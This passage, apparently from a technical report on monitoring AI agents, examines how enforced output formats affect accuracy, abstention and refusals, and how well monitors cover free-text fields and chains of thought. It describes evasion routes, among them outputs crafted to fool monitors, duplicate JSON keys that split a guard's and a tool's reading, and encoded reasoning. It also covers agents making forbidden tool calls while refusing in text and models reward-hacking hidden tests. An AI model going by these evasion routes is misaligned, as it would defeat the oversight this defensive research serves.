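Three of the four closed models lost no performance on average when the prompt asked for a format, and some did better on the logic puzzles. In a sample of cases where GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast did better with a format, most of the free-text failures were real reasoning errors. Lee and colleagues suggest that the template helped the models work through the constraints in order. They can't tell whether the models avoid the loss because of training on structured outputs, other training or scale. All four are small or fast models, and stronger ones have appeared since, so a current frontier model could well lose almost no performance for simple schemas.

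GPT-5.4 nano's results show why an operator should still test the exact grammar. With JSON enforced, the model stayed within a few points of its free-text scores. With the other three formats, it lost 8.9 to 59.4 points, depending on the format and task. The largest loss was on mathematics in XML, where the model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and grammar, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4 nano. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI's training for structured output had focused on JSON and did not carry over to the other formats.

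The operator has to choose a format that suits both the monitor and the model. If a monitor was trained on data in an in-house XML format, enforcing that format would put the model's outputs in the monitor's distribution, but it could push the model far outside its own.

### A proof about masking

In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, masking cannot lower a model's expected accuracy. Let *x* be the prompt, *R* the reasoning that the model has already written, and *Y* the correct answer, which has *T* tokens. The unconstrained model writes *Y* with probability P(Y | x, R), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At each step the mask divides the probability of a surviving token by the valid mass α. If the mask allows every token of *Y*, then

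P_mask(Y | x, R) = P(Y | x, R) / (α₁ · α₂ · … · α_T).

No valid mass α is greater than 1, so masking can't lower the probability of the correct answer, and it raises that probability if the mask removes anything along the way. For example, if the model writes the correct answer half the time and the valid masses multiply to 0.8, masking raises its accuracy to 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%.

The same holds for a model that always takes the most likely token. If it reaches the correct answer without a mask, every token it chose was valid, so it would choose the same tokens with the mask.

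Experiments with open models of up to 27 billion parameters agree with the proof. With the prompt and the expected format held constant, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. The headline gain of 17.4 points came from Llama 3 8B on the last-letter task. Enforcing JSON alone left the score unchanged at 53.6%, but it rose to 71.0% when the schema also required exactly four letters. In one case the model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then written "oya" as its answer, and the schema forced it to add the missing letter.

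Nguyen and colleagues call such rules validity constraints. These constraints help when the operator knows something about the correct answer in advance. For example, if an operator lists the hotels that a booking assistant may choose from, the assistant could become more accurate as well as easier to monitor.

### What the proof assumes

An operator can't avoid the capability loss from the format instruction by removing it from the prompt and relying on the mask alone, at least when the grammar covers the whole output. Lee and colleagues excluded that setup from their experiments because it produced incoherent text.

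The proof also requires the reasoning to be held fixed. If the format covers the reasoning too, the mask can change how the model reasons, and the proof shows only that the effect could go either way. GPT-5.4 nano's collapse in XML is therefore consistent with the proof. Nguyen and colleagues also found that forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but Qwen3.5 4B lost 6.6 points on a set of competition problems.

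The mask must allow the correct answer. Lee and colleagues' XML grammar for mathematics forbids the signs < and > inside text fields, so a model can't write an inequality in the usual way. Nguyen and colleagues tested a stronger mismatch on film reviews, where the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative" but the decoder allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points on four models. When the decoder allowed exactly the two words in the prompt, accuracy hardly changed.

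A correct answer in the wrong format has to count as wrong. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K when it was free to ignore the JSON format, because almost none of its outputs parsed, and 86.7% when the decoder enforced the format. Even a correct JSON record counted as a failure if it was inside a Markdown code block. Strict scoring is the right test for a monitor designed to read bare records, though it seems harsh to someone who only wants the answer.

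The proof also compares masking only with a single unconstrained attempt. In the earlier two-token example, the model produces a valid output beginning with *b* 36% of the time. If that output is correct, masking raises accuracy to 40%. Checking outputs and retrying would raise it to 86%, because retrying preserves the relative probabilities of the valid outputs, which strongly favor *b*. So masking can be no worse than a single unconstrained attempt and still be much less accurate than retrying, which enforces the same format.

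Lee et al. and Nguyen et al. agree on the main point, that most of the capability loss comes from asking for a different kind of answer. The decoder lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, which doesn't contradict the proof because Lee et al. accepted correct answers in any format and applied the grammar to the reasoning as well.

### Very small models

Some operators run small models on phones or in-house machines. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple tasks such as arithmetic and logic. The prompt asked for JSON, and the decoder either left the output unconstrained or enforced a schema with room only for the answer.

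Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. When only valid answers could count as correct, accuracy fell from 12.0% to 11.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate under enforcement.

The kind of error changed more than the number of usable answers. Valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, so an operator who treats malformed outputs as a sign that the model is struggling would lose that warning.

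Ray's calendar test is closer to an agent's work. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to turn each of 200 requests into a call that creates a meeting. Every call was valid with or without format enforcement, but enforcement lowered the share with the correct details from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the new mistakes were wrong durations. In one case, the model turned a request for a 30-minute meeting into a call for a 180-minute one.

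Masking alone probably doesn't explain this drop. If every output was already valid without the mask, a mask that allowed exactly the valid outputs should have changed almost nothing. The engine may have been stricter than the validator, for example about spacing or field order, or the two runs may have differed in some other way. Ray identifies the field that went wrong but not the cause. The result is a good reason to check the contents of tool calls after switching on enforcement, but it is weak evidence for how large the drop would be in other systems.

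It is also the only test of tool calls among these studies. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where the format is part of the task. A guard like TS-Guard would need the operator to replace the agent's shell with a separate typed tool for each kind of action, and none of the studies measures how much capability an agent loses from that change. For a capable coding agent, the loss could be much larger than a few points lost to a fixed format.

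### The wording of field names

A field name is also text that the model reads before it fills in the field. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) replaced the name "steps" with an instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all the reasoning, while keeping the fields, their order and the decoder the same.

Having the decoder enforce the long field name while the prompt still called the field "steps" raised Qwen2.5 7B's GSM8K score from 81.3% to 89.1% but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's from 60.5% to 48.5%. Using the long name in both places raised Llama's score to 68.5%. The mismatch between prompt and decoder may therefore have caused Llama's drop, although Qwen's score rose despite the same mismatch.

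Most effects on a harder set of mathematics problems were too small to distinguish from chance. Some results depended on how the model chose its tokens. With the new field name, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gained 6.4 points on GSM8K when it always took the most likely token, but lost 13.4 when it sampled more randomly.

An operator should try several field names on the model, and use the same name in the prompt and the schema. But renaming a field to recover accuracy also changes the text that the monitor reads. If the monitor's training data contain "steps", a program should restore that name before passing the record to the monitor.

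### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

The most reliable remedy is to let the model reason in its own way and format only the result. Tam and colleagues had already found that answering in natural language and then converting the answer gave nearly the same scores as free text for most models. The gains from writing a draft before constrained decoding fit the same explanation.

Lee and colleagues tested two versions on the open-weight models. The two-turn version, which rewrites a free answer in a second call, significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with direct formatting and reduced it in two. In the other version, the model produces a hidden reasoning trace before its formatted answer. This improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11, with a larger average improvement (9.2 points, against 6.8). Only the two-turn version recovered some of the lost writing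 quality.

The two-turn version roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* avoids the second call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the decoder then forces it to finish with a JSON record, which adds only 5 to 20 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues report gains of up to 27%, but the model's reasoning was identical to that in the free-text baseline, so the gain came from extracting answers more reliably.

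When an opening brace could also trigger the start of the record, the decoder sometimes cut the reasoning short, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by more than 30%. Using only the token that marks the end of the text as the trigger largely solved this.

The later experiments in *Constrained Decoding* compare this method with reasoning inside a JSON field. Both columns for each task use enforced formats and validity constraints:

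| Model | GSM8K, reasoning in JSON | GSM8K, free reasoning first | Last letters, reasoning in JSON | Last letters, free reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 77.8% | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 43.8% | 56.6% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 77.1% | 82.8% | 0.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.9% | 91.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.9% | 93.9% | 88.9% | 92.8% |

Models usually did better when they reasoned freely, and this let some of them do a task that they could hardly do inside JSON. The gap was much smaller for the Qwen models, and Qwen3 8B did slightly better on the last-letters task when it reasoned inside the JSON. Using a second call gave scores within three points of the single-call method for all these models.

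### The price for monitoring

This remedy recovers accuracy by leaving the format of most of the output unconstrained. If a model reasons for 300 tokens and then writes a 15-token record, about 95% of its text is free prose, which a monitor trained on the records doesn't cover. Requesting a format also hardly affects hidden reasoning. In Lee and colleagues' tests, less than 3% of the sentences in the reasoning traces mentioned formatting.

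Keeping the reasoning in a JSON field wouldn't solve the problem, because that field is free text too. A schema with no room for reasoning would keep the whole visible output in a narrow format. That may be acceptable for routine bookings or for classification, where it lowers performance only slightly or even improves it, but it is likely to lower performance substantially on tasks that need several steps of reasoning.

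A text monitor can stay in distribution by reading only the final record, provided another monitor covers the reasoning. An activation probe can't separate the record from the reasoning as easily, because activations within the record also depend on the reasoning before it. An operator who adds free-form reasoning should therefore retrain the probe, or at least reset its threshold, on records the model wrote after reasoning.

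## What a fixed format does to refusing and abstaining

Most of the accuracy tests in the previous section used questions that had an answer, but agents also receive requests for which the right response is to do nothing. A model refuses when it declines for safety reasons, and abstains when none of the available answers is right. In free text it can do either in its own words, but under a schema it can decline only if the schema has a value for declining. Without that value, constrained decoding forces a model that would have declined to output a valid record of some other action.

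### A router with three tools

Suppose a travel assistant must send each request to one of three tools, and a user asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, which fits none of them. The table shows how often a hypothetical model gives each answer without a mask and with three versions of a mask. For simplicity, the mask applies to whole answers instead of tokens.

| Answer | No mask | Three tools only | "None" added | "None" added and explained in the prompt |
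|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence declining | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "None" | 10% | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| Book a hotel | 15% | 50% | 37.5% | 15% |
| Get the weather | 10% | 33% | 25% | 10% |
| Convert currency | 5% | 17% | 12.5% | 5% |

Without a mask, the model declines 70% of the time. When the mask allows only the three tools, it books a hotel half the time. With "None" added to the list, the model still calls a tool three times out of four, because it usually declines in a sentence, which the mask blocks. The last column assumes that the prompt tells the model to write "None" when nothing fits, and that the model then always declines that way.

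The mask also removes evidence that a monitor could use. Without the mask, a text classifier would receive a sentence saying that no tool applies, and a guard would have no tool call to judge. With the mask, both receive a well-formed hotel booking. A guard that also reads the user's request could detect the mismatch, but a monitor that reads only the record could not.

### What masking repaired

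Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested whether models still abstain when the schema lets them. (Janghoon Lee did not work on *The Format Tax*.) The test used 200 user requests from MetaTool, a benchmark for choosing tools. Each request appears once with a list of ten tools that includes the right one, and once with ten tools that don't fit. The prompt tells the model to answer "None" if no tool applies. When none of the listed tools fit, the prompt also includes two examples answered "None".

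Lee compared three conditions with identical prompts. The model could answer freely in up to 256 tokens, had to stop after one line, or had to stop after one line under a mask that allowed only the ten tool names and "None". The one-line condition is needed because a grammar determines both where an output ends and which tokens it may contain, and comparing only free and masked answers would mix the two effects. The table gives the share of correct answers for three small Qwen3 models, in English and Korean.

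| Model | A tool fits: free | One line | Masked | No tool fits: free | One line | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 26.0% | 16.5% | 43.0% | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 18.5% | 6.0% | 38.5% | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 33.8% | 34.0% | 45.0% | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 30.9% | 30.5% | 41.0% | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| 4B, English | 12.9% | 66.6% | 72.5% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% |
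| 4B, Korean | 6.0% | 55.2% | 68.7% | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% |

When a tool fitted the request, masked answers were more accurate than free answers in every row. When no tool fitted, they were less accurate in five of the six rows, by up to 29.5 points, and four of these drops were too large to be explained by chance. Masking raised accuracy by 7.7 points on average across both kinds of request, so an operator who looked only at the average would have approved it.

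When no tool fitted, the two smaller models named one 17 to 24 percentage points more often under the mask than in free answers. The largest model behaved differently. Its free answers often named several tools, which Lee counted as wrong, and the mask forced it to pick one.

The smallest model's Korean results show why the middle condition matters. Stopping after one line lowered abstention accuracy by 20.0 points, and the mask then raised it by 19.5, so comparing only free and masked answers would have shown almost no effect.

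Relative to one-line answers, the mask turned 698 wrong responses into correct abstentions. Of these, 545 had contained no readable answer, and none had been a correct decision that the scoring rule rejected. Lee concludes that the mask repairs unreadable output but doesn't improve judgment. The model could still have made a sound decision when its output was unreadable, so the count doesn't establish whether it could already identify when to abstain. But the accuracy figures also support Lee's conclusion, because they imply that the mask turned about 1,180 correct abstentions into wrong responses, considerably more than the 698 it corrected.

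An operator with access to token probabilities could partially replace the lost signal by logging how much probability the mask removes at the first token. In a follow-up analysis, Lee found that this quantity was a weak predictor of the harm to abstention below about 0.48 and a strong one above that, but it was not reliable for the smallest model. It may also be uninformative in a chat interface, where the models tend to begin with words that no tool name starts with. There, the median probability removed was at least 0.99 for the two larger models, which leaves almost no room for it to vary between requests.

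Lee's main results come from plain text completion, which is not how most operators run such models. With the chat format, at most 1.8% of unmasked answers were unreadable, compared with 9% to 65% without it. A mask would therefore fix far fewer answers in a chat deployment, but it could still break correct abstentions. Lee did not test masked answers in the chat format.

### Gains and losses on the same schema

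An earlier experiment found large effects in both directions. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared free answers with JSON answers in which a mask limited the tool name to a list that included "None". The paper measured reliability as the share of MetaTool requests with no suitable tool for which the model answered that none was suitable. It measured tool selection on RoTBench, a separate set of 105 cases.

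| Model | Reliability, free | Reliability, masked | Tool selection, free | Tool selection, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 83.6% | 60.9% | 12.4% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.3% | 78.4% | 49.5% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 66.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.6% | 72.3% | 56.2% | 62.9% |

The smaller Qwen model's reliability fell 22.7 points even though it could still answer "None". Lee, Song and colleagues suggest that the list biased it toward naming a tool. The larger Qwen model's reliability didn't change, and it chose the right RoTBench tool in 30 more of the 105 cases, mainly because the mask eliminated format errors. Their experiment had no one-line condition, so these figures combine the effects of the JSON layout, the stopping point and the mask.

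Models that abstained well without the mask gained least or lost most. Lee's later study found the same pattern across 16 models in two languages. Each extra point of abstention accuracy before masking was associated with a change under the mask that was about 0.6 points worse. This is partly because a model that starts near the top has more accuracy to lose. Even so, an operator shouldn't expect a model that abstains well in free text to do as well under a schema.

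Renaming the tools can recover some of the loss. Lee, Song and colleagues gave each tool a name that the model itself tended to generate from the tool's description. This raised the smaller Qwen model's masked reliability from 60.9% to 74.5%, but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's from 72.3% to 65.5%.

A format can also stop a model from acting when it should. Lee describes work by Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) in which open-weight models stopped calling tools entirely under a JSON schema. The grammar blocked the angle bracket that begins a tool call in Qwen's notation. A monitor that counts abstentions could wrongly register this as unusual caution.

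### How providers return refusals

The main commercial interfaces let refusals bypass the schema. When OpenAI introduced structured outputs in 2024, it added a separate refusal field to its responses so that a developer's software could tell a refusal from an answer. According to OpenAI's current guide, a refusal need not follow the schema. Anthropic's refusals also override the schema and carry the stop reason "refusal". Google Cloud's reference for Gemini lists SAFETY among the reasons a reply can end. If a filter blocks a streamed reply, the content field is empty.

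A monitor never receives these refusals if the operator's software passes on only valid records. They also arrive as successful responses, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, so an operator who tracks only errors will miss them. Anthropic recommends automatically sending a refused request to another Claude model, so the user may see an ordinary answer and no sign of the refusal. The operator should still log the original refusal, because repeated refusals can reveal an attack.

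Anthropic uses the refusal stop reason when a classifier interrupts the reply, and adds the policy category involved, such as cyber harm. When the model itself refuses, the refusal may come back as standard text, so an operator has to check both the reply and the stop reason for refusals.

OpenAI's interface has no separate field for abstaining. According to OpenAI, the model always tries to follow the schema and may invent values if the input is unrelated to it. OpenAI advises developers to tell the model to return empty values or a set sentence when this happens. The interface also requires every field in the schema, so the model can leave a field without a value only if the developer explicitly allows a null. Operators who host an open model must also provide a way for it to refuse, because a mask that covers the whole output blocks refusals along with any other invalid text.

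### Refusing in words and acting through tools

A model that refuses harmful requests in chat may not refuse them as a tool-using agent. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with simulated tools in areas such as finance and medicine. It gave the models requests for data they should not access, many written as jailbreaks, and recorded both their tool calls and their final replies.

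In some runs, the model attempted a forbidden call and then refused in its final reply. Even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 runs, or about 5%. Among runs with a text refusal under this prompt, the share that also contained a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, that share reached 79.3% for GPT-5.2.

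Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the forbidden call as simultaneous, but they scored only the reply that followed the last tool call. Some models may have made the call, seen what it returned and then declined to share it. In a third of the runs, the test software also blocked forbidden calls and told the model so, which could have prompted a refusal. The 219 cases are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that models refuse while making a forbidden call, but they are good evidence that a monitor can't treat a refusal in the final reply as proof that the agent did nothing wrong.

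In the same data, models often stay safe by not calling a tool at all. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other models in 21% to 33%, but Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. A format that requires a tool call at every step would rule out the most common safe behaviour. Cartagena and Teixeira did not impose such a format, so nobody has measured how many of those runs would have become harmful.

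The prompt about authorisation raised the share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. Blocking the calls did not detectably change how often models attempted them, although the test could have missed a difference of less than about 10 points.

### An explicit way to decline

These results suggest that any schema that makes the model choose an action should include a value for declining, and that the prompt should use the same word for that value and say when it applies. The operator should then test the model on requests where it should act as well as requests where it should decline, because a model that always answers "None" would get a perfect score on the second kind.

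A short list of reasons for the model to choose from, such as "no suitable tool", "not authorised" and "unsafe", would restore some of the information that the schema removed. It would also keep the record in a narrow format, whereas a free-text explanation may contain prose of a kind the monitor didn't see in training. The model could still pick the wrong reason, so the monitor should check it.

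The drawback is that the monitor must learn to handle declining as another kind of output. A guard trained only on tool calls has no examples of records without one. An activation probe may flag a correct refusal because the harmful request still affects the model's activations. The monitor's training data therefore need to include refusals of harmful requests, labelled harmless, as well as ordinary abstentions. They also need cases in which declining is the wrong action, such as an agent answering "None" when it should report a fault.

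Declines may be rare, so setting a threshold for them alone may be slow. By the calculation in the section on probes, it requires at least 59 tasks that end in a harmless decline. If 2% of tasks end that way, collecting 59 takes about 2,950 tasks.

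## How outputs leave the format

A refusal written in ordinary prose violates the schema, so any parser will detect it. Other outputs can leave the monitor's training distribution without breaking a rule. The free-text fields of a valid record can hold code, commands or prose of a kind that was absent from the monitor's training data. The model can also write text that the grammar doesn't cover, most importantly its chain of thought. An operator needs a separate check for each of these three cases, and only the check for invalid syntax is simple.

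### Invalid syntax

A validator finds every invalid output, whether it comes from an unenforced format, a token limit or a refusal, so the operator can count these outputs exactly. Sorting them also helps the operator find the cause. A rise in truncated records suggests that the token limit is too low, while failures clustered around one user or web page suggest that someone is pushing the model out of the format.

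The guard and the tool also have to parse each record the same way. If a record contains the field "path" twice, some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. The guard could then approve deleting one file while the tool deletes another. To prevent this, the operator can parse the output once, reject repeated field names, and give the guard and the tool the same parsed record.

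### Free text inside valid records

A validator accepts anything in a free-text field. The message field of an email tool can hold a polite reply, a Python script or a long block of encoded data. In ToolRosetta, several guards blocked far more harmless actions when the same actions arrived as shell commands inside valid calls.

The operator can find the weak spots before the model writes anything by listing every field that accepts an arbitrary string. A program can then compare the strings in use in each of these fields with those in the monitor's training data. Comparing one field at a time is better than averaging over the whole record, because braces and field names never change and would dilute any measure of unfamiliarity.

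A program can also try to parse the string as code. This works fairly well for Python but badly for shell, because almost any short English phrase is a syntactically valid shell command. The program therefore has to check whether the first word names a real command. Even then, a script can assemble or download a dangerous command while it runs, and no inspection of the string will reveal what the script does.

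### Why the parse rate overstates coverage

The share of outputs that parse is easy to measure, but it can overstate how much of the text the format constrains. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 tool calls, all of which parse. Sixty check the status of a job chosen from a list of eight. The other 40 call execute_bash, whose only argument is a command string. Each call uses 12 tokens for the tool name, field names and punctuation. A job name adds 3 tokens, and a command string, which is a script, adds 188. The command strings therefore contain 7,520 of the 8,900 tokens, or 84%, and the format doesn't restrict their contents.

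| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Calls that parse | 100% |
| Calls with no free-text field | 60% |
| Tokens outside free-text fields | 15.5% |
| Information in choices from fixed lists | 3.6% |
| Calls able to delete files or send data that have no free text | 0% |

The fourth row counts 1 bit for the choice between two tools, 3 bits for the choice among eight jobs, and 1 bit for each token of a script, which is a guess. The fixed choices then carry 280 bits and the scripts carry 7,520. An operator with access to token probabilities could measure the bits per token instead.

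The last row matters most for safety, because status checks can't do any harm. But it is too pessimistic if the monitor's developers trained it on shell scripts, since free text of a familiar kind is still in distribution. A more useful definition is

coverage = (consequential calls whose whole content resembles the training data) / (all consequential calls).

If 10 of the 40 scripts are one-line commands like those in the training data, coverage is 25%. Even full coverage wouldn't replace labelling a sample of real calls.

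### Templates for reasoning

Software can easily count the tokens that fall outside the grammar if the operator can see them. Most of these tokens are usually in the chain of thought, particularly when the operator lets the model reason freely to recover lost accuracy. The providers' grammars for JSON replies don't apply to the model's thinking, so an operator who rents a model and wants its thinking to follow a template has to ask for that in the prompt.

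*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such requests work. It paired 300 mathematics, science and common-sense questions with six kinds of instruction, such as to reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, or wrap the reasoning in JSON. Six open reasoning models answered the questions under two conditions. In one, the instruction applied to the reasoning trace, and in the other, it applied to reasoning that the models had to write out in the answer.

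On average, the models followed the instruction 57.3% of the time in their answers and 15.6% of the time in their reasoning. None of the six ever followed the JSON instruction in its reasoning, though OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed it 75% of the time in its answers.

The 15.6% is a generous estimate of how well a template would work. The language instructions raise the average, because all six models obeyed more than 27% of them and DeepSeek-R1 obeyed every one. GPT-OSS-120B also met the word limit about a fifth of the time with no instruction. Compliance tended to be lower on harder sets of problems. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a set and its compliance averaged 0.78, though with only five sets per model. So a template seems most likely to fail on the problems that need the most reasoning.

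Researchers from OpenAI and several universities studied a wider range of models in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026), which introduced a test suite called CoT-Control. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, the suite has more than 13,000 tasks. Each task adds one instruction about the reasoning to a problem from one of five existing benchmarks, which include science questions, tool calls and software repairs. The model might have to avoid certain keywords, use only lowercase letters, or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

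The 13 models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 5% of the time with instructions such as solving a genetics problem without the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. The models understood the task. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

### Why weak control helps a monitor

These results make reasoning harder to keep in a fixed format but easier to trust. A model that can't keep the word "chromosome" out of its reasoning probably can't keep out the signs of a harmful plan either. A monitor then has to handle varied prose, but the model hasn't tailored that prose to the monitor. The model's weak control over its reasoning therefore protects against deliberate departures from the format, but not against accidental drift.

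OpenAI acknowledges that following an instruction is only a stand-in for hiding something on purpose. The researchers tried two ways to get closer to testing deliberate hiding. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance slightly. An automated search found prompts that produced high compliance with the instructions used in the search, but those prompts worked poorly on new instructions.

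Models' compliance with instructions about their chains of thought rose within six months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three of the company's models on CoT-Control's question-answering tasks. Longer chains are harder to control, so the fairest comparison is between chains of similar length. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compliance was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. (The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but for chains of 10,000 characters, which are probably two or three times as long.) Compliance rose for all eight types of instruction. In one example, Astra solved a physics problem while alternating between uppercase and lowercase letters throughout.

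Nobody has fully explained the increase. In the earlier study, an open model's compliance fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, but Astra's rose. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the wording of Astra's reasoning. It found that control rose along with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase control. They expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

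An operator may therefore be able to get the strongest models to reason in a fixed template just by asking. But a model that can fit its reasoning to a template also has more of the skill it would need to write reasoning that serves its own ends, so the reasoning becomes less trustworthy at about the point where a fixed format becomes practical.

### How little training it takes

A developer could instead train a model to keep its reasoning in a template. In April 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian fine-tuned four open models on the kinds of instruction in *ReasonIF* and tested them on CoT-Control. Average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8% after only 240 examples. Both suites include an instruction to use capital letters, but leaving it out reduces the gain only from 5.9 to 5.0 points.

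This suggests that the models already had some capacity for control, which mild training pressure can bring out. Nishimura-Gasparian didn't test whether the trained models were harder to monitor, and 8.8% is still low. Even so, a developer who rewards a model for keeping its reasoning in a schema might also make it better at leaving things out of that reasoning.

A program made the training examples for the JSON instruction by putting the model's ordinary reasoning inside a record with a single field named "reasoning". Such a record passes a validator, but its entire content is one free-text string, so it would not help a monitor trained on separate, labelled steps. Even this format was hard to teach. When Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on similar data, its compliance with the JSON instruction rose only from 0% to 9%.

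### Clearer reasoning without a template

Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor while leaving its wording free. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning makes its output predictable. For each prompt *x*, the model writes several pairs of reasoning *z* and output *o*. The reward for a pair is

(1/|o|) · [ ln p(o | x, z) − ln p̄(o | x) ],

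where |o| is the number of tokens in the output, p(o | x, z) is the probability of the output after its own reasoning, and p̄(o | x) is the average of its probabilities after each of the chains sampled for that prompt. Suppose an output has probability 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, and the bracket equals ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If all the chains were filler, the output would be equally likely after each of them and the reward would be zero.

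The method caps the reward for chains that are already informative, so training concentrates on the rest. It also limits how far the model's outputs after a given chain may drift from the original model's. Without this limit, the model could raise its reward by inventing a private code in which innocent phrases stand for particular outputs. The method never uses a monitor's verdicts, so the model gets no information about what a particular monitor flags.

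Anwar and colleagues first applied the new training to models whose reasoning had become hard to monitor. One model wrote code that passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught 1.4% of these hacks. After the training, the monitor caught 37.4%, and its false-positive rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training without the limit on outputs raised the catch rate to 54.5% but also raised the false-positive rate to 20.1%. Part of the benefit came from better behaviour rather than clearer reasoning, since the share of hacked solutions fell from 86.3% to 26.6%.

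They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model, derived from DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning had not been degraded. They stopped its chains of thought at various points and had two language-model monitors and an activation probe predict whether the response would be unsafe. The table gives their balanced accuracy on three sets of harmful requests, before and after training.

| Requests | GPT-4.1 nano | Qwen3.5 35B | Activation probe |
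|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

All nine figures improved without any template for the reasoning. The gains are moderate, and it is unclear whether they would carry over to stronger agents, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge. The training didn't clearly increase control. One version of GPT-OSS-120B had already been trained to reason briefly. Its length-adjusted compliance on CoT-Control's science questions was 6.1% before the new training and 6.0% or 7.0% after it, depending on the setting.

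But this kind of training is itself a distribution shift for a monitor that needs familiar input. It lengthened GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on a set of ethical questions from 33 sentences to 61. Operators who adopt the method should expect to reset the monitor's threshold and perhaps retrain the monitor.

### Rejecting, retrying and escalating

A system that detects an output outside the format can reject it, ask the model to try again, or send the output to a more expensive monitor. The hypothetical monitor from the first section shows how these choices differ. Inside the format, it catches 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Outside the format, it catches 60% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Under accidental drift, a fifth of all outputs fall outside the format.

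Suppose also that each retry has an 80% chance of producing an output in the format, and that a harmful output is still harmful on the second attempt. Suppose the expensive monitor catches 90% of harmful outputs outside the format and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In the third column, an attacker knows these rates and chooses whichever form is caught less often.

| Treatment of outputs outside the format | Harmful stopped, accidental drift | Harmful stopped, form chosen to evade | Harmless stopped |
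|---|---|---|---|
| Usual monitor reads them | 88% | 60% | 2.8% |
| Reject | 96% | 95% | 20.8% |
| Retry once, then reject | 95.2% | 95% | 5.0% |
| Expensive monitor reads them | 94% | 90% | 1.2% |

Rejection removes the incentive to leave the format, since no output outside it gets through. But it also blocks a fifth of the harmless outputs. Blocking harmless outputs may be tolerable when constrained decoding keeps invalid outputs rare, but it is unworkable for a template on reasoning. At the compliance rates in *ReasonIF*, the system would reject most chains of thought, and all of them if the template were JSON.

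Retrying returns most harmless outputs to the format if a second attempt is likely to succeed, but with reasoning it often isn't. Kwon and colleagues told each model when its reasoning had broken the instruction and let it try once more. Compliance rose by an average of 16.6 points but stayed below 45% for every model. The gain was largest for the word limit, partly because models often reasoned more briefly the second time, so the average probably overstates how much a retry would help with a template.

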